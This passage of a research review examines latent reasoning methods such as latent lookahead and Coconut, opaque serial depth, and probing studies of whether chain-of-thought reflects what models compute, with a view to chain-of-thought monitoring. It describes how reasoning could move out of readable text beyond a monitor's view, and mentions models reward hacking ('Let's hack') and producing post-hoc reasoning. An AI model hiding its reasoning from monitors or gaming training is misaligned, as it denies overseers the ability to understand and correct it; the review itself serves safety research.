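*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) has a more suitable design. It compares models trained on the same children's stories with different objectives, including next-token and multi-token prediction but not consistency training. It trains linear probes on the frozen models to predict the tokens at each of 20 distances. Researchers could run such probes on every layer of a model before and after consistency training, using finished text. They would also need a control model trained on the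 same responses with only the next-token loss, since fine-tuning on a model's own output could by itself change the hidden states.

Jacobi decoding would also make patching easier to interpret. Researchers could fill the block with the same arbitrary tokens in two runs, replace the state at "in" in one run with the state from another text, and check whether the model's prediction at the third position changes within a single pass. The tokens in between would be identical and uninformative, so any effect would have to travel through the stored activations, without the hints from visible words that complicate Pal and colleagues' results. A null result would still be inconclusive, because "Madison Square Garden" would remain in the context.

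## Latent lookahead training: feeding hidden states back before choosing a token

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) introduced latent lookahead training, in which a model feeds its hidden states back in as stand-ins for the next few tokens before it chooses a visible one. In Jacobi decoding, by contrast, a model passes guessed tokens from one pass to the next, so people can read everything it passes on. Unlike extra prediction heads, latent lookahead also lets the model carry out a longer chain of computation between visible tokens. The training greatly improved small models' Sudoku results but did little for pretrained language models.

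### Settling one cell by looking at the next

In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. In Noci and colleagues' example, the first blank cell could hold 1 or 3. The next blank cell can only hold 3, which leaves 1 for the first. A model that writes the solution in order must choose the first number before it reaches the cell that determines it.

An ordinary model could still work this out, because the whole puzzle is in the prompt. But harder puzzles need long chains of such deductions, and the number of layers limits how many the model can make before it writes a number. Latent lookahead gives it more passes:

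1. The model runs on the text so far. It appends its final hidden state at the last token to the context, where the embedding of a next token would normally go.
2. It runs again, appends the new final state, and continues until it has added τ latent steps.
3. It runs once more over the text and all the latent steps, then chooses the next visible token from the final state at the first latent step.

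The latent steps can attend to each other in both directions, so the first can use information computed in the later ones. Visible tokens attend only to earlier positions, including earlier latent steps.

Training scores each latent step on the real token it stands for. Let Zᵢ be the τ latent steps after token i, and pⱼ the prediction at the j-th of them. The two losses are

L_latent = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log pⱼ(xᵢ₊ⱼ | x₁ … xᵢ, Zᵢ), with j running from 1 to τ

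L_next = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ, earlier latent steps)

and the model minimises their sum. In L_latent, i covers only the positions where the model looks ahead. The targets are the same as in multi-token prediction, but the model keeps the extra computation when it generates text instead of discarding it after training.

### Results on puzzles

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four tasks. In ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "Every wug is a blicket" and has to follow a chain of them to find which of two categories something belongs to. The model looked ahead once, right after the question, with enough latent steps to cover the whole solution: 19 for small Sudokus, 70 for full ones and 5 for ProsQA. One comparison model received the same number of pause tokens, which are blank tokens that give it extra positions to compute in. The table shows the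 percentage of correct solutions.

| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Next-token prediction | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |

The gain on full Sudokus is far too large to be chance, but the gain on Maze could be, since latent lookahead solved only 43 of the 200 test mazes and ordinary training solved 37.

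Pause tokens match latent lookahead in context length but not in the number of layers applied in sequence. The two-layer model processes all the pause tokens in parallel, so its computation passes through only two layers, whereas 19 latent steps and a final pass take it through 40. Noci and colleagues therefore trained deeper ordinary models on small Sudokus. Accuracy rose from 78.0 percent with two layers to 82.4 with 16, then fell to 80.0 with 32. A latent lookahead model with 15 passes, equivalent to about 30 layers, reached 89 percent. They conclude that depth alone can't explain the gain. But a 32-layer model also has many more weights to fit to only 1,800 training puzzles, which may have lowered its accuracy.

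Another comparison avoids this problem by using the same two layers and the same number of passes, but scoring only the last latent step. The resulting model did better than one trained the ordinary way and worse than one trained with full latent lookahead, so both the extra passes and the training on future tokens seem to help. Extra prediction heads helped less, and their benefit levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew.

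Since the latent steps cover the whole solution, the model could also write all the tokens at once, but this was less accurate than writing them one at a time. This is probably because, when the model writes one token at a time, the latent steps serve as a draft that it can correct based on the numbers it has already written. Accuracy also fell when each latent step could attend only to earlier ones.

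### What the latent steps decode to

To see what the latent steps represent, Noci and colleagues applied the model's own readout to them and compared the probabilities of the numbers 1 to 4. As the model added latent steps, its prediction at the first step moved towards the correct number. By the end, many latent steps clearly favoured one number, while others split the probability between several.

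They describe the split states as superpositions, in which one state represents several possible continuations at once. Feeding the state back preserves this information, which would be lost by choosing a token. But any language model spreads its probability when it is unsure, so a split between 1 and 3 doesn't show that the model is exploring both options. The evidence would be stronger if later latent steps contained the separate consequences of a 1 and of a 3, and if patching showed that the model uses them.

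### Cost and limits

Latent steps at the same position depend on each other, so the model can't compute them in parallel. Each training update for full Sudokus takes 71 passes in sequence, and the gradient has to flow back through all of them. Using lookahead at more positions adds much less time, because latent steps at different positions can't attend to each other, so the model can compute them in parallel.

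Results were much weaker when Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to pretrained models by fine-tuning. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy on GSM8K went from 38.0 percent to 39.0 with four latent steps and 37.9 with six. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, it went from 24.0 percent to 23.0 with four steps and 26.8 with six, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. In a Qwen2.5 model half that size, 16 latent steps raised GSM8K accuracy from 46.3 to 47.0 percent, and Sudoku results didn't improve.

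Noci and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each fine-tuning experiment with only one random seed and tested only small and medium-sized models. They suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, which would leave less to gain from latent lookahead training.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) offers evidence for a different explanation. Pretraining may teach a model to settle on one token in its last layers, which could make its final state a poor place to keep several options open. The researchers fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several token embeddings and measured how evenly its final prediction spread probability across tokens. Early in pretraining the spread was almost even, but as pretraining went on, the probability increasingly concentrated on a few tokens. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

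### Coconut: latent steps in place of written reasoning

Latent lookahead builds on Coconut, a method from Meta that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut also feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input, but its latent steps replace reasoning that the model would otherwise write out. Training starts with full written solutions and removes them in stages. At stage k, latent steps replace the first k steps of the reasoning, and the loss covers only what remains. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes this as

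L(k) = − log p(sₖ₊₁ … s_M | x, hₖ)

where x is the question, s₁ … s_M are the written steps and hₖ is the latent state that replaces the first k of them. No term scores what hₖ itself predicts. In latent lookahead, by contrast, the latent steps stand for text that the model goes on to write anyway, including the chain of statements in ProsQA.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

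| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens as the latent steps | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the reasoning | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Answers only | 76.7 | 16.5 |

To see what the latent steps did in ProsQA, Hao and colleagues stopped them early and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, after one latent step, the most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two steps, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a category that follows from one of the alternatives to "lempus". They interpret this as a breadth-first search that follows several paths at once and drops the bad ones.

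Their own table casts doubt on this, because on ProsQA the staged training works almost as well without latent steps. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a model with pause tokens, which feeds no hidden states back. When they removed the latent steps from a trained Coconut model, its ProsQA accuracy fell from 98.0 to 97.8 percent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by at most 1.0 point in four models. In Coconut, they found that the final answer was the most likely category from the first latent step, so the model had apparently solved the puzzle while reading the question. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also reports that disturbing the latent steps has little effect, and suggests that the model relies on shortcuts.

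Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) controlled for training data in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent steps. On ProsQA, Coconut models did exactly as well when answering immediately as with latent steps.

The latent steps appear to matter more in arithmetic. Removing them cut the accuracy of Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model on GSM8K from 35.7 to 7.7 percent. This drop overstates the steps' importance, since a model trained on answers alone gets about 16 percent, so some of the drop must come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. But patching also supports the view that the steps matter. When the researchers ran the model on a different problem and restored only the latent steps from the original one, its output moved most of the way back towards the original answer. The same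 patch had no effect on ProsQA.

Models trained from scratch also seem to use their latent steps more. In a two-layer Coconut model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found states that favoured the correct next category but left substantial probability on its neighbours. Removing the latent steps reduced accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent, but this drop, too, is hard to interpret. They had trained the model to name the first category on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on, so with no latent steps it may have named a category from the wrong point on the path. Still, Noci and colleagues' puzzle models were also small and trained from scratch, so the negative results on fine-tuned Coconut models may not apply to them.

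### How many layers fit between two visible tokens

The case for monitoring written reasoning rests on the limited number of layers a model has between visible tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind make this precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token. Take a model with 28 layers, and use five latent steps where the method has them:

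| Method | Passes before the next visible token | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 1 | 28 |
| Extra prediction heads | 1 | 28 |
| Five pause tokens | 1 | 28 |
| Coconut, five latent steps | 6 | 168 |
| Latent lookahead, five latent steps | 6 | 168 |

Feeding a hidden state back into the bottom layer lengthens the computation, because the state goes through all 28 layers again. Extra heads make more predictions from the same 28 layers, and pause tokens widen the computation without lengthening it. Five passes produce the five latent steps and a sixth processes them, which gives 6 × 28 = 168 layers. In latent lookahead, the next visible token gets this full depth only because the latent steps attend to each other in both directions. If the first latent step couldn't attend to the others, that token would be computed through only 56 layers, though later tokens could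 still draw on the rest.

It isn't always clear what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give an approximate formula for standard transformers in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*:

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values in a hidden state and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. For 28 layers, 4,096 values and 2,048 tokens, the depth is 28 × 76 = 2,128, and five latent steps raise it to 12,768. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, so eight latent steps would give this medium-sized model a greater depth than any of those models.

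### Depth compared with probe accuracy

Probe accuracy shows what a hidden state contains, but it is weak evidence of how much reasoning the model can do without writing it out. SEED's training made later tokens easier to decode near the top of the model, but the model still had 28 layers between visible tokens. Feeding hidden states back into the model removes that 28-layer limit, even if no probe can decode anything from them. Developers can also calculate this depth, the number of layers between visible tokens, from a model's design before they train it.

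However, greater depth only raises the limit on how much hidden reasoning a model can do. Coconut had six or seven times the usual depth on ProsQA and evidently didn't need it. Finding out whether a model does more hidden reasoning requires experiments such as patching.

Monitoring also depends on which part of the chain of computation people can read. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that feeds a hidden state forward alongside every written token. It correctly argues that this leaves total serial depth essentially unchanged, since writing T tokens with L layers already involves a chain of about T × L layers. But in an ordinary model the chain passes through a written token after every L layers, whereas in this design it can continue through the hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the design as a very large increase in opaque depth.

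The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a technique that improved Astra, a leading OpenAI model, but makes it reveal less of its thinking. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before each token. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of its current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Even that increase would be much smaller than the sixfold increase from five latent steps.

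### Whether real tokens keep the latent steps readable

If people could read the latent steps, most of this extra depth would no longer be opaque. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows the size of this effect in DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises a block of text over as many as 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from one round to the next. The model's opaque depth is roughly 48 times that of a single round if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if they can.

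Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether an intermediate state is interpretable. We can test whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or ask what training optimised it for, since states trained to imitate human text are more likely to keep their ordinary meaning. Latent lookahead does better than Coconut by the second standard, because its loss ties each latent step to a real token. A monitor could apply the model's readout to the latent steps and see a draft of the upcoming text.

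The latent steps may contain more than that draft. The latent loss applies to the states after the final pass, but the vectors the model feeds back come from earlier passes. Training shapes most of those vectors only indirectly, by making them useful to later passes. Even a state that predicts the right token can also hold information that the readout ignores. For reasons like these, Sheffield and colleagues don't count a state as readable if training sends gradients back through it, as latent lookahead training does.

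Latent steps can be readable even without direct supervision. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined arithmetic problems that models trained with Coconut and a similar method, CODI, answered correctly. In 65 to 93 percent of cases, they found a complete valid solution among the top ten decoded tokens, if they also allowed numbers from the question. They found solutions to unrelated problems in at most 8 percent of cases. But both methods learn from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining may be harder to read.

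A direct test of latent lookahead would replace each vector the model feeds back with the embedding of the token it decodes to, or with a mixture of embeddings if the vector is split between several tokens. If the model still solved as many Sudokus, the readable part of the latent steps would be enough for that performance. If it solved fewer, it might be using information that the readout misses, or it might just be unaccustomed to such inputs. Training a second model with the replacements in place would help distinguish these two explanations.

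## Chain of thought: how much is settled before it is written

A model without latent steps can reason only with its visible text and stored activations. The task mostly determines how much of the outcome those activations already contain when the writing starts. Researchers can often predict the final answer from the activations before the reasoning begins on easy questions, but only when the reasoning is nearly complete on tasks with many dependent steps. There is no direct evidence yet on whether multi-token or consistency training changes this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

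### Looking ahead from inside the reasoning

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) probed models' hidden states while the models reasoned in writing. Each probe was a small network that read one hidden state and predicted the final answer, the total length of the reasoning or one of the next eight tokens. The study used twelve tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that the researchers had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 model wrote about a tenth as much as Qwen3-32B and reasoned more directly, so the researchers treat its foresight as an upper bound.

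In one of the tasks, Parity, the models determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They keep count in writing as they go through the sequence. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, about chance. Right after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. Working out the answer one digit early would have been easy, but the models apparently relied on writing out the last step.

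A probe that reads a single state could miss information spread over several positions. On Parity, though, the models also do little better than chance when they have to answer without reasoning, so their hidden states probably didn't contain the answer before they reasoned.

On commonsense questions and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the answer probe's accuracy rose sharply within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a coarse gist of the answer rather than a plan, because on almost all tasks the early probe was less accurate than the model answering directly. This shows that the early state contains less than the model can work out when it has to answer at once, but not what kind of process produced the signal.

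For each of the next eight tokens, a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. In the specially trained model, accuracy was above 50 percent for the next two tokens and then declined, especially on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. It declined less on Parity and on Cycle, a task that involves following links around a ring. Reasoning on these two tasks follows a regular pattern, so later tokens are probably predictable without any planning, as in Hanna and Ameisen's counting example. Accuracy was much lower in Qwen3-32B on all tasks, and the difference between the two models was largest on the regular ones.

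The results for the length probes were similar. The probes worked well on Parity, where the length of the reasoning grows with the length of the input, and poorly on Cycle, where it depends on a path the model has not yet found.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters questions with two possible answers. They recorded the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. Their probe was the difference between the average state before "yes" answers and the average state before "no" answers. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

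| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2 | 87.0 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0 | 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 79.6 | 87.0 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 |

The probe predicts the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong. The model got 13 percent of the anachronism questions wrong, and the probe could only reach an AUC of 1.000 by predicting those errors too. Prediction was weakest on logical deduction in all five models, which is what we would expect if the models worked out more of the answer in writing.

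The first row is puzzling, however, because reasoning shouldn't have raised accuracy by 12 points if the answer was already settled. AUC measures only ranking, so a model might rank the statements well but say "yes" too often when it answers directly, and reasoning might correct that bias. The prompts also differed, since the worked examples in the direct version contained no reasoning. In either case, the answer a probe predicts before the reasoning isn't necessarily the one the model would give if it had to answer immediately.

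Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on questions the model had answered correctly. This changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, and on the anachronism questions it changed more than half of the answers in every model. The models mostly didn't need the written reasoning to answer these questions, but they often followed it when it supported a different answer.

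Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in a random direction of the same size. In one example, the model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues take such results as evidence of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model determines its answer before the chain of thought. But they steered at every token the model generated and left the state before the reasoning unchanged. The experiment shows that this direction influences the answer and that the model may invent a premise to support it, but not that the earlier state had already determined the answer. Patching only the state at the colon would test that better.

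Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They cut the reasoning off at various points and predicted the final answer in three ways:

- a probe that combined the hidden states from all positions so far
- forced answering, which makes the model itself answer immediately
- a monitor, a second language model that read the text and named an answer only if the text indicated one

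On MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions, the probe reading its activations and the monitor reading its text improved at less similar rates than they did for DeepSeek-R1.

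They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. Forced answering is better evidence of this than the probe, because it shows what the model would answer without the rest of the text. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Not all of the reasoning was performative, though, since backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially.

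### What an answer probe may be reading

A probe that seems to detect the final answer may instead detect an answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one and later answered correctly. They trained one probe on these states to predict the candidate about to appear and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer.

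In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time and the second 22.1 percent, close to the 18.6 percent expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, and right 85.7 percent of the time one token before it.

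Researchers should therefore check which word comes next before treating a high probe score as a sign that the model has decided. This doesn't undermine the MMLU results, though. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that could read the whole preceding text, the final answer was far easier to decode than the next candidate. Because the model, task and probe all changed, they can't say which caused the reversal.

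The text is purely a report after the fact only if the model already had the answer and would have given the same one without writing anything. Decoding the hidden states tests the first condition, and removing the text tests the second. Much of the reasoning on easy questions meets both conditions, while the reasoning on Parity meets neither. Many cases fall in between, because a model can have a preliminary answer and still change it in response to what it writes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares internal signs that a model has committed to an answer with the answer's appearance in the text, across nine models and seven sets of problems. On average, the two were aligned at only 61.9 percent of steps.

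### Why hard tasks still need the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. Hard tasks force the model to use its text as working memory, which they call necessity. Models may also tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, which they call propensity. For example, models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity less robust, since a penalty on long reasoning or an awareness of being monitored could weaken it.

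Most of the evidence for after-the-fact reasoning comes from tasks that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the speaker argues that researchers overstate unfaithfulness by focusing too much on such tasks. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond supports this. But the argument is only partly reassuring, because some harmful actions may not take much reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues note.

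Other experiments test whether models use the content of their written reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different question. This lowered the probability of the original answer in every model tested, so the models were not just using the text as room for unrelated hidden computation. But the size of the drop doesn't show how much the original reasoning helped, because reasoning about the wrong question may itself mislead a model.

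*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared short and long versions of the same reasoning. When every number was blanked out of the reasoning for arithmetic problems, the longer version helped more than usual, while meaningless filler of the same length gave none of that benefit. This suggests that the words matter even without the numbers.

Hidden states can still contain information that the written text does not. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a patching experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers copied the hidden state of one token from a written solution into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. The model then often answered correctly, even when the written solution had ended in a wrong answer.

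### What models can do without writing

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. He measured difficulty by how long people take to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take people about 3.5 minutes, and the problem length at which the best models succeed half the time had been doubling every nine months. If the trend continued, the best models a year later would solve half of the problems that take people almost nine minutes.

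Some models do better if the prompt contains filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the problem. Like pause tokens, it only gives the model more positions to compute in.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models this way in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, and none of the models wrote any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers.

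| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 hardly needed the filler, so tasks like these are too easy to show whether the newest models need written reasoning. The GPT-5.5 figures are less certain than most of the others because OpenAI's interface doesn't let researchers insert the filler into the model's answer.

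In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5 to 44.5 percent without making its other multiplications less accurate. The output did not show how the model checked the condition. Baherwani and colleagues present this as a demonstration of what the model can do, not as a case of a model evading a monitor.

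Some of the benefit of filler may not come from extra computation on the problem. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when it couldn't attend to the question. Training the model to use filler, by reinforcement learning or imitation, produced no lasting benefit.

Filler has helped with chains of facts too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an earlier result in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that combine three facts. But models don't automatically learn to combine facts this way. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained models that answered questions about single facts with 97 percent accuracy. But the models failed on questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" unless the people involved had appeared in similar combinations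 during pretraining.

### Why multi-token training might move reasoning out of the text

The star graphs are the clearest reason to expect a shift. Bachmann and Nagarajan's next-token models could solve them by writing the path backwards from the goal, which amounts to reasoning in writing. Huang and colleagues' multi-token models wrote the path forwards and got the first step right, so they must have done the search in their activations. If something similar happens in language, a multi-token model could skip written steps that a next-token model would need.

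Reinforcement learning after pretraining could amplify this. It usually rewards correct answers, sometimes with a penalty for length, so a model that can do more computation in its activations could earn the same reward with less text, even if the multi-token loss itself did not favor shorter text.

Some evidence suggests that training hidden states directly can have this effect. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes an experiment that changed reinforcement learning for looped models so that the reward also applied to the intermediate hidden states. The models' answers to mathematics problems became substantially shorter than under the usual method, although the reward depended only on correctness. But looping also gives these models extra sequential depth.

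*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) deliberately replaces written reasoning with latent vectors. Its method, C-MTP, divides the reasoning into spans of several tokens, replaces each span with one vector, and trains that vector with a multi-token loss to predict the span's tokens. Multi-token prediction can therefore help remove text, but the design removes the text here by feeding latent vectors back into the model, as Coconut does.

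### Why the shift might be small

Extra prediction heads can change how a model uses its depth but don't add to it, so tasks that require more depth will still need written intermediate steps. The star graphs had paths of only a few nodes, short enough for a small transformer to trace back.

The training signal also has a limited range. Multi-token models usually learn to predict two to eight tokens ahead, while the reasoning of a model like Qwen3-32B can run to thousands. Mahajan and colleagues argue that multi-token prediction mostly captures short-range dependencies, and in the probes reported in *LightMTP*, the advantage of parallel heads was gone by 12 tokens. Xu and colleagues measured even shorter foresight in ordinary models on most tasks. Training could therefore make a model much better at predicting the next phrase without giving it any information about how a long solution ends.

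The loss also trains a multi-token model to predict the steps of any written solution in the training text, several tokens at a time. The model therefore learns to anticipate the reasoning, and the loss does not reward it for skipping steps.

Consistency training preserves the text even more directly, because its target is the block that the original model would have written. But it changes how much computation goes into each token. When a model settles several tokens in one pass, the later ones can't build on the final choice of the earlier ones, so those tokens can't serve as working memory for each other. Yet Hu and colleagues' much faster model lost no accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Either the solutions didn't depend on writing every token in sequence, or the model had moved some of the work that depended on earlier tokens into its activations. The first explanation may be enough, since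 much of a written solution consists of predictable wording and repeated expressions. In either case, the model does less sequential computation over the whole solution than before.

### The nearest comparisons

No controlled study seems to have measured how multi-token or consistency training affects the length of models' written reasoning, their accuracy without it and how faithfully it reflects their decisions. Such a study would compare models that differ only in whether they had this training. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) compares the losses and accuracy of a suitable set of models, pretrained with different objectives at up to 1.2 billion parameters. After further training on mathematics, its improved multi-token objective beat the standard one by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH-500, but these scores don't show whether the better model relied less on its written steps.

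DeepSeek-R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3's base model, which *LightMTP* describes as the first large frontier model pretrained with multi-token prediction. R1 still writes long chains of thought, and Boppana and colleagues found that on GPQA-Diamond its text and its activations approached the answer at almost the same rate. Multi-token pretraining evidently doesn't stop a model from using written reasoning on hard problems.

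But there is no version of R1 built on an otherwise identical next-token model, so nobody knows whether that version would write more. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded R1 for correct answers, may also have influenced its reasoning much more than the pretraining objective. And DeepSeek's design puts less pressure on the hidden state to encode future tokens than parallel heads would. On MMLU, the answer was readable earlier in R1 than in the smaller models trained on its outputs, but this doesn't settle the question because those models were built on Qwen2.5 and differ from R1 in size as well as in pretraining.

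Baherwani and colleagues' results allow another rough comparison, between two model families that have adopted multi-token training. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest arithmetic score without reasoning among the open models, at 34.5 percent before any filler was added. The two GLM models scored about 12 percent, near the bottom. If multi-token training has a large effect on this ability, other differences between the models hide it. Baherwani and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, because they couldn't control how providers ran each one.

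DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison, though of a different method. It revises its text in blocks but otherwise has nearly the same architecture as an ordinary Gemma 4 model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found that monitors could learn about as much from its text as from Gemma 4's. Limiting what passed between rounds of revision to the eight most likely tokens at each position didn't reduce its benchmark scores, which suggests that it wasn't relying on much hidden information passed between rounds. The researchers caution that this may not hold for future models, for example after extensive reinforcement learning. Still, the result shows that a model can finish many tokens at once without its reasoning becoming less useful to a monitor.

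### Shorter reasoning and readable reasoning

Even if multi-token training did shorten the text, monitors might not lose much. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained to solve tasks with fewer tokens. It defines faithfulness as how well the reasoning reflects the model's decisions on related inputs, and monitorability as whether the reasoning reveals that a change to the input altered the answer. Faithfulness fell in most settings, mainly because the models became less consistent. Monitorability held up better, because the reasoning still mentioned what had influenced the answer even when it was much shorter.

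Developers can also train for readable reasoning directly. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) made reasoning easier to monitor on safety benchmarks and shortened it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes training models so that the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a model that can stop at an intermediate layer and is trained to do so more often. This should leave less room for hidden computation and push more of the reasoning into text. Any of these methods might offset a shift caused by multi-token training, but nobody seems to have combined them with it.

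### What developers could report

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and noted that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report opaque serial depth as well.

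Measuring a model's depth alone wouldn't reveal a shift caused by multi-token training, because the extra heads don't change the model's depth. OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth also doesn't show how much reasoning Astra does within that depth.

Accuracy without written reasoning would be more informative, particularly if developers reported it for versions of a model with and without multi-token training. They could give both versions the same reinforcement learning, then replace the reasoning with an ellipsis, as Cox and colleagues did, and count how many answers change. The length of the reasoning would be harder to interpret, since a model may write less only because it has learned to stop sooner. The problems would also have to be hard enough that at least one version needs written reasoning. If both versions could answer immediately, the test couldn't detect a difference between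 them.

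## Translating hidden states into words

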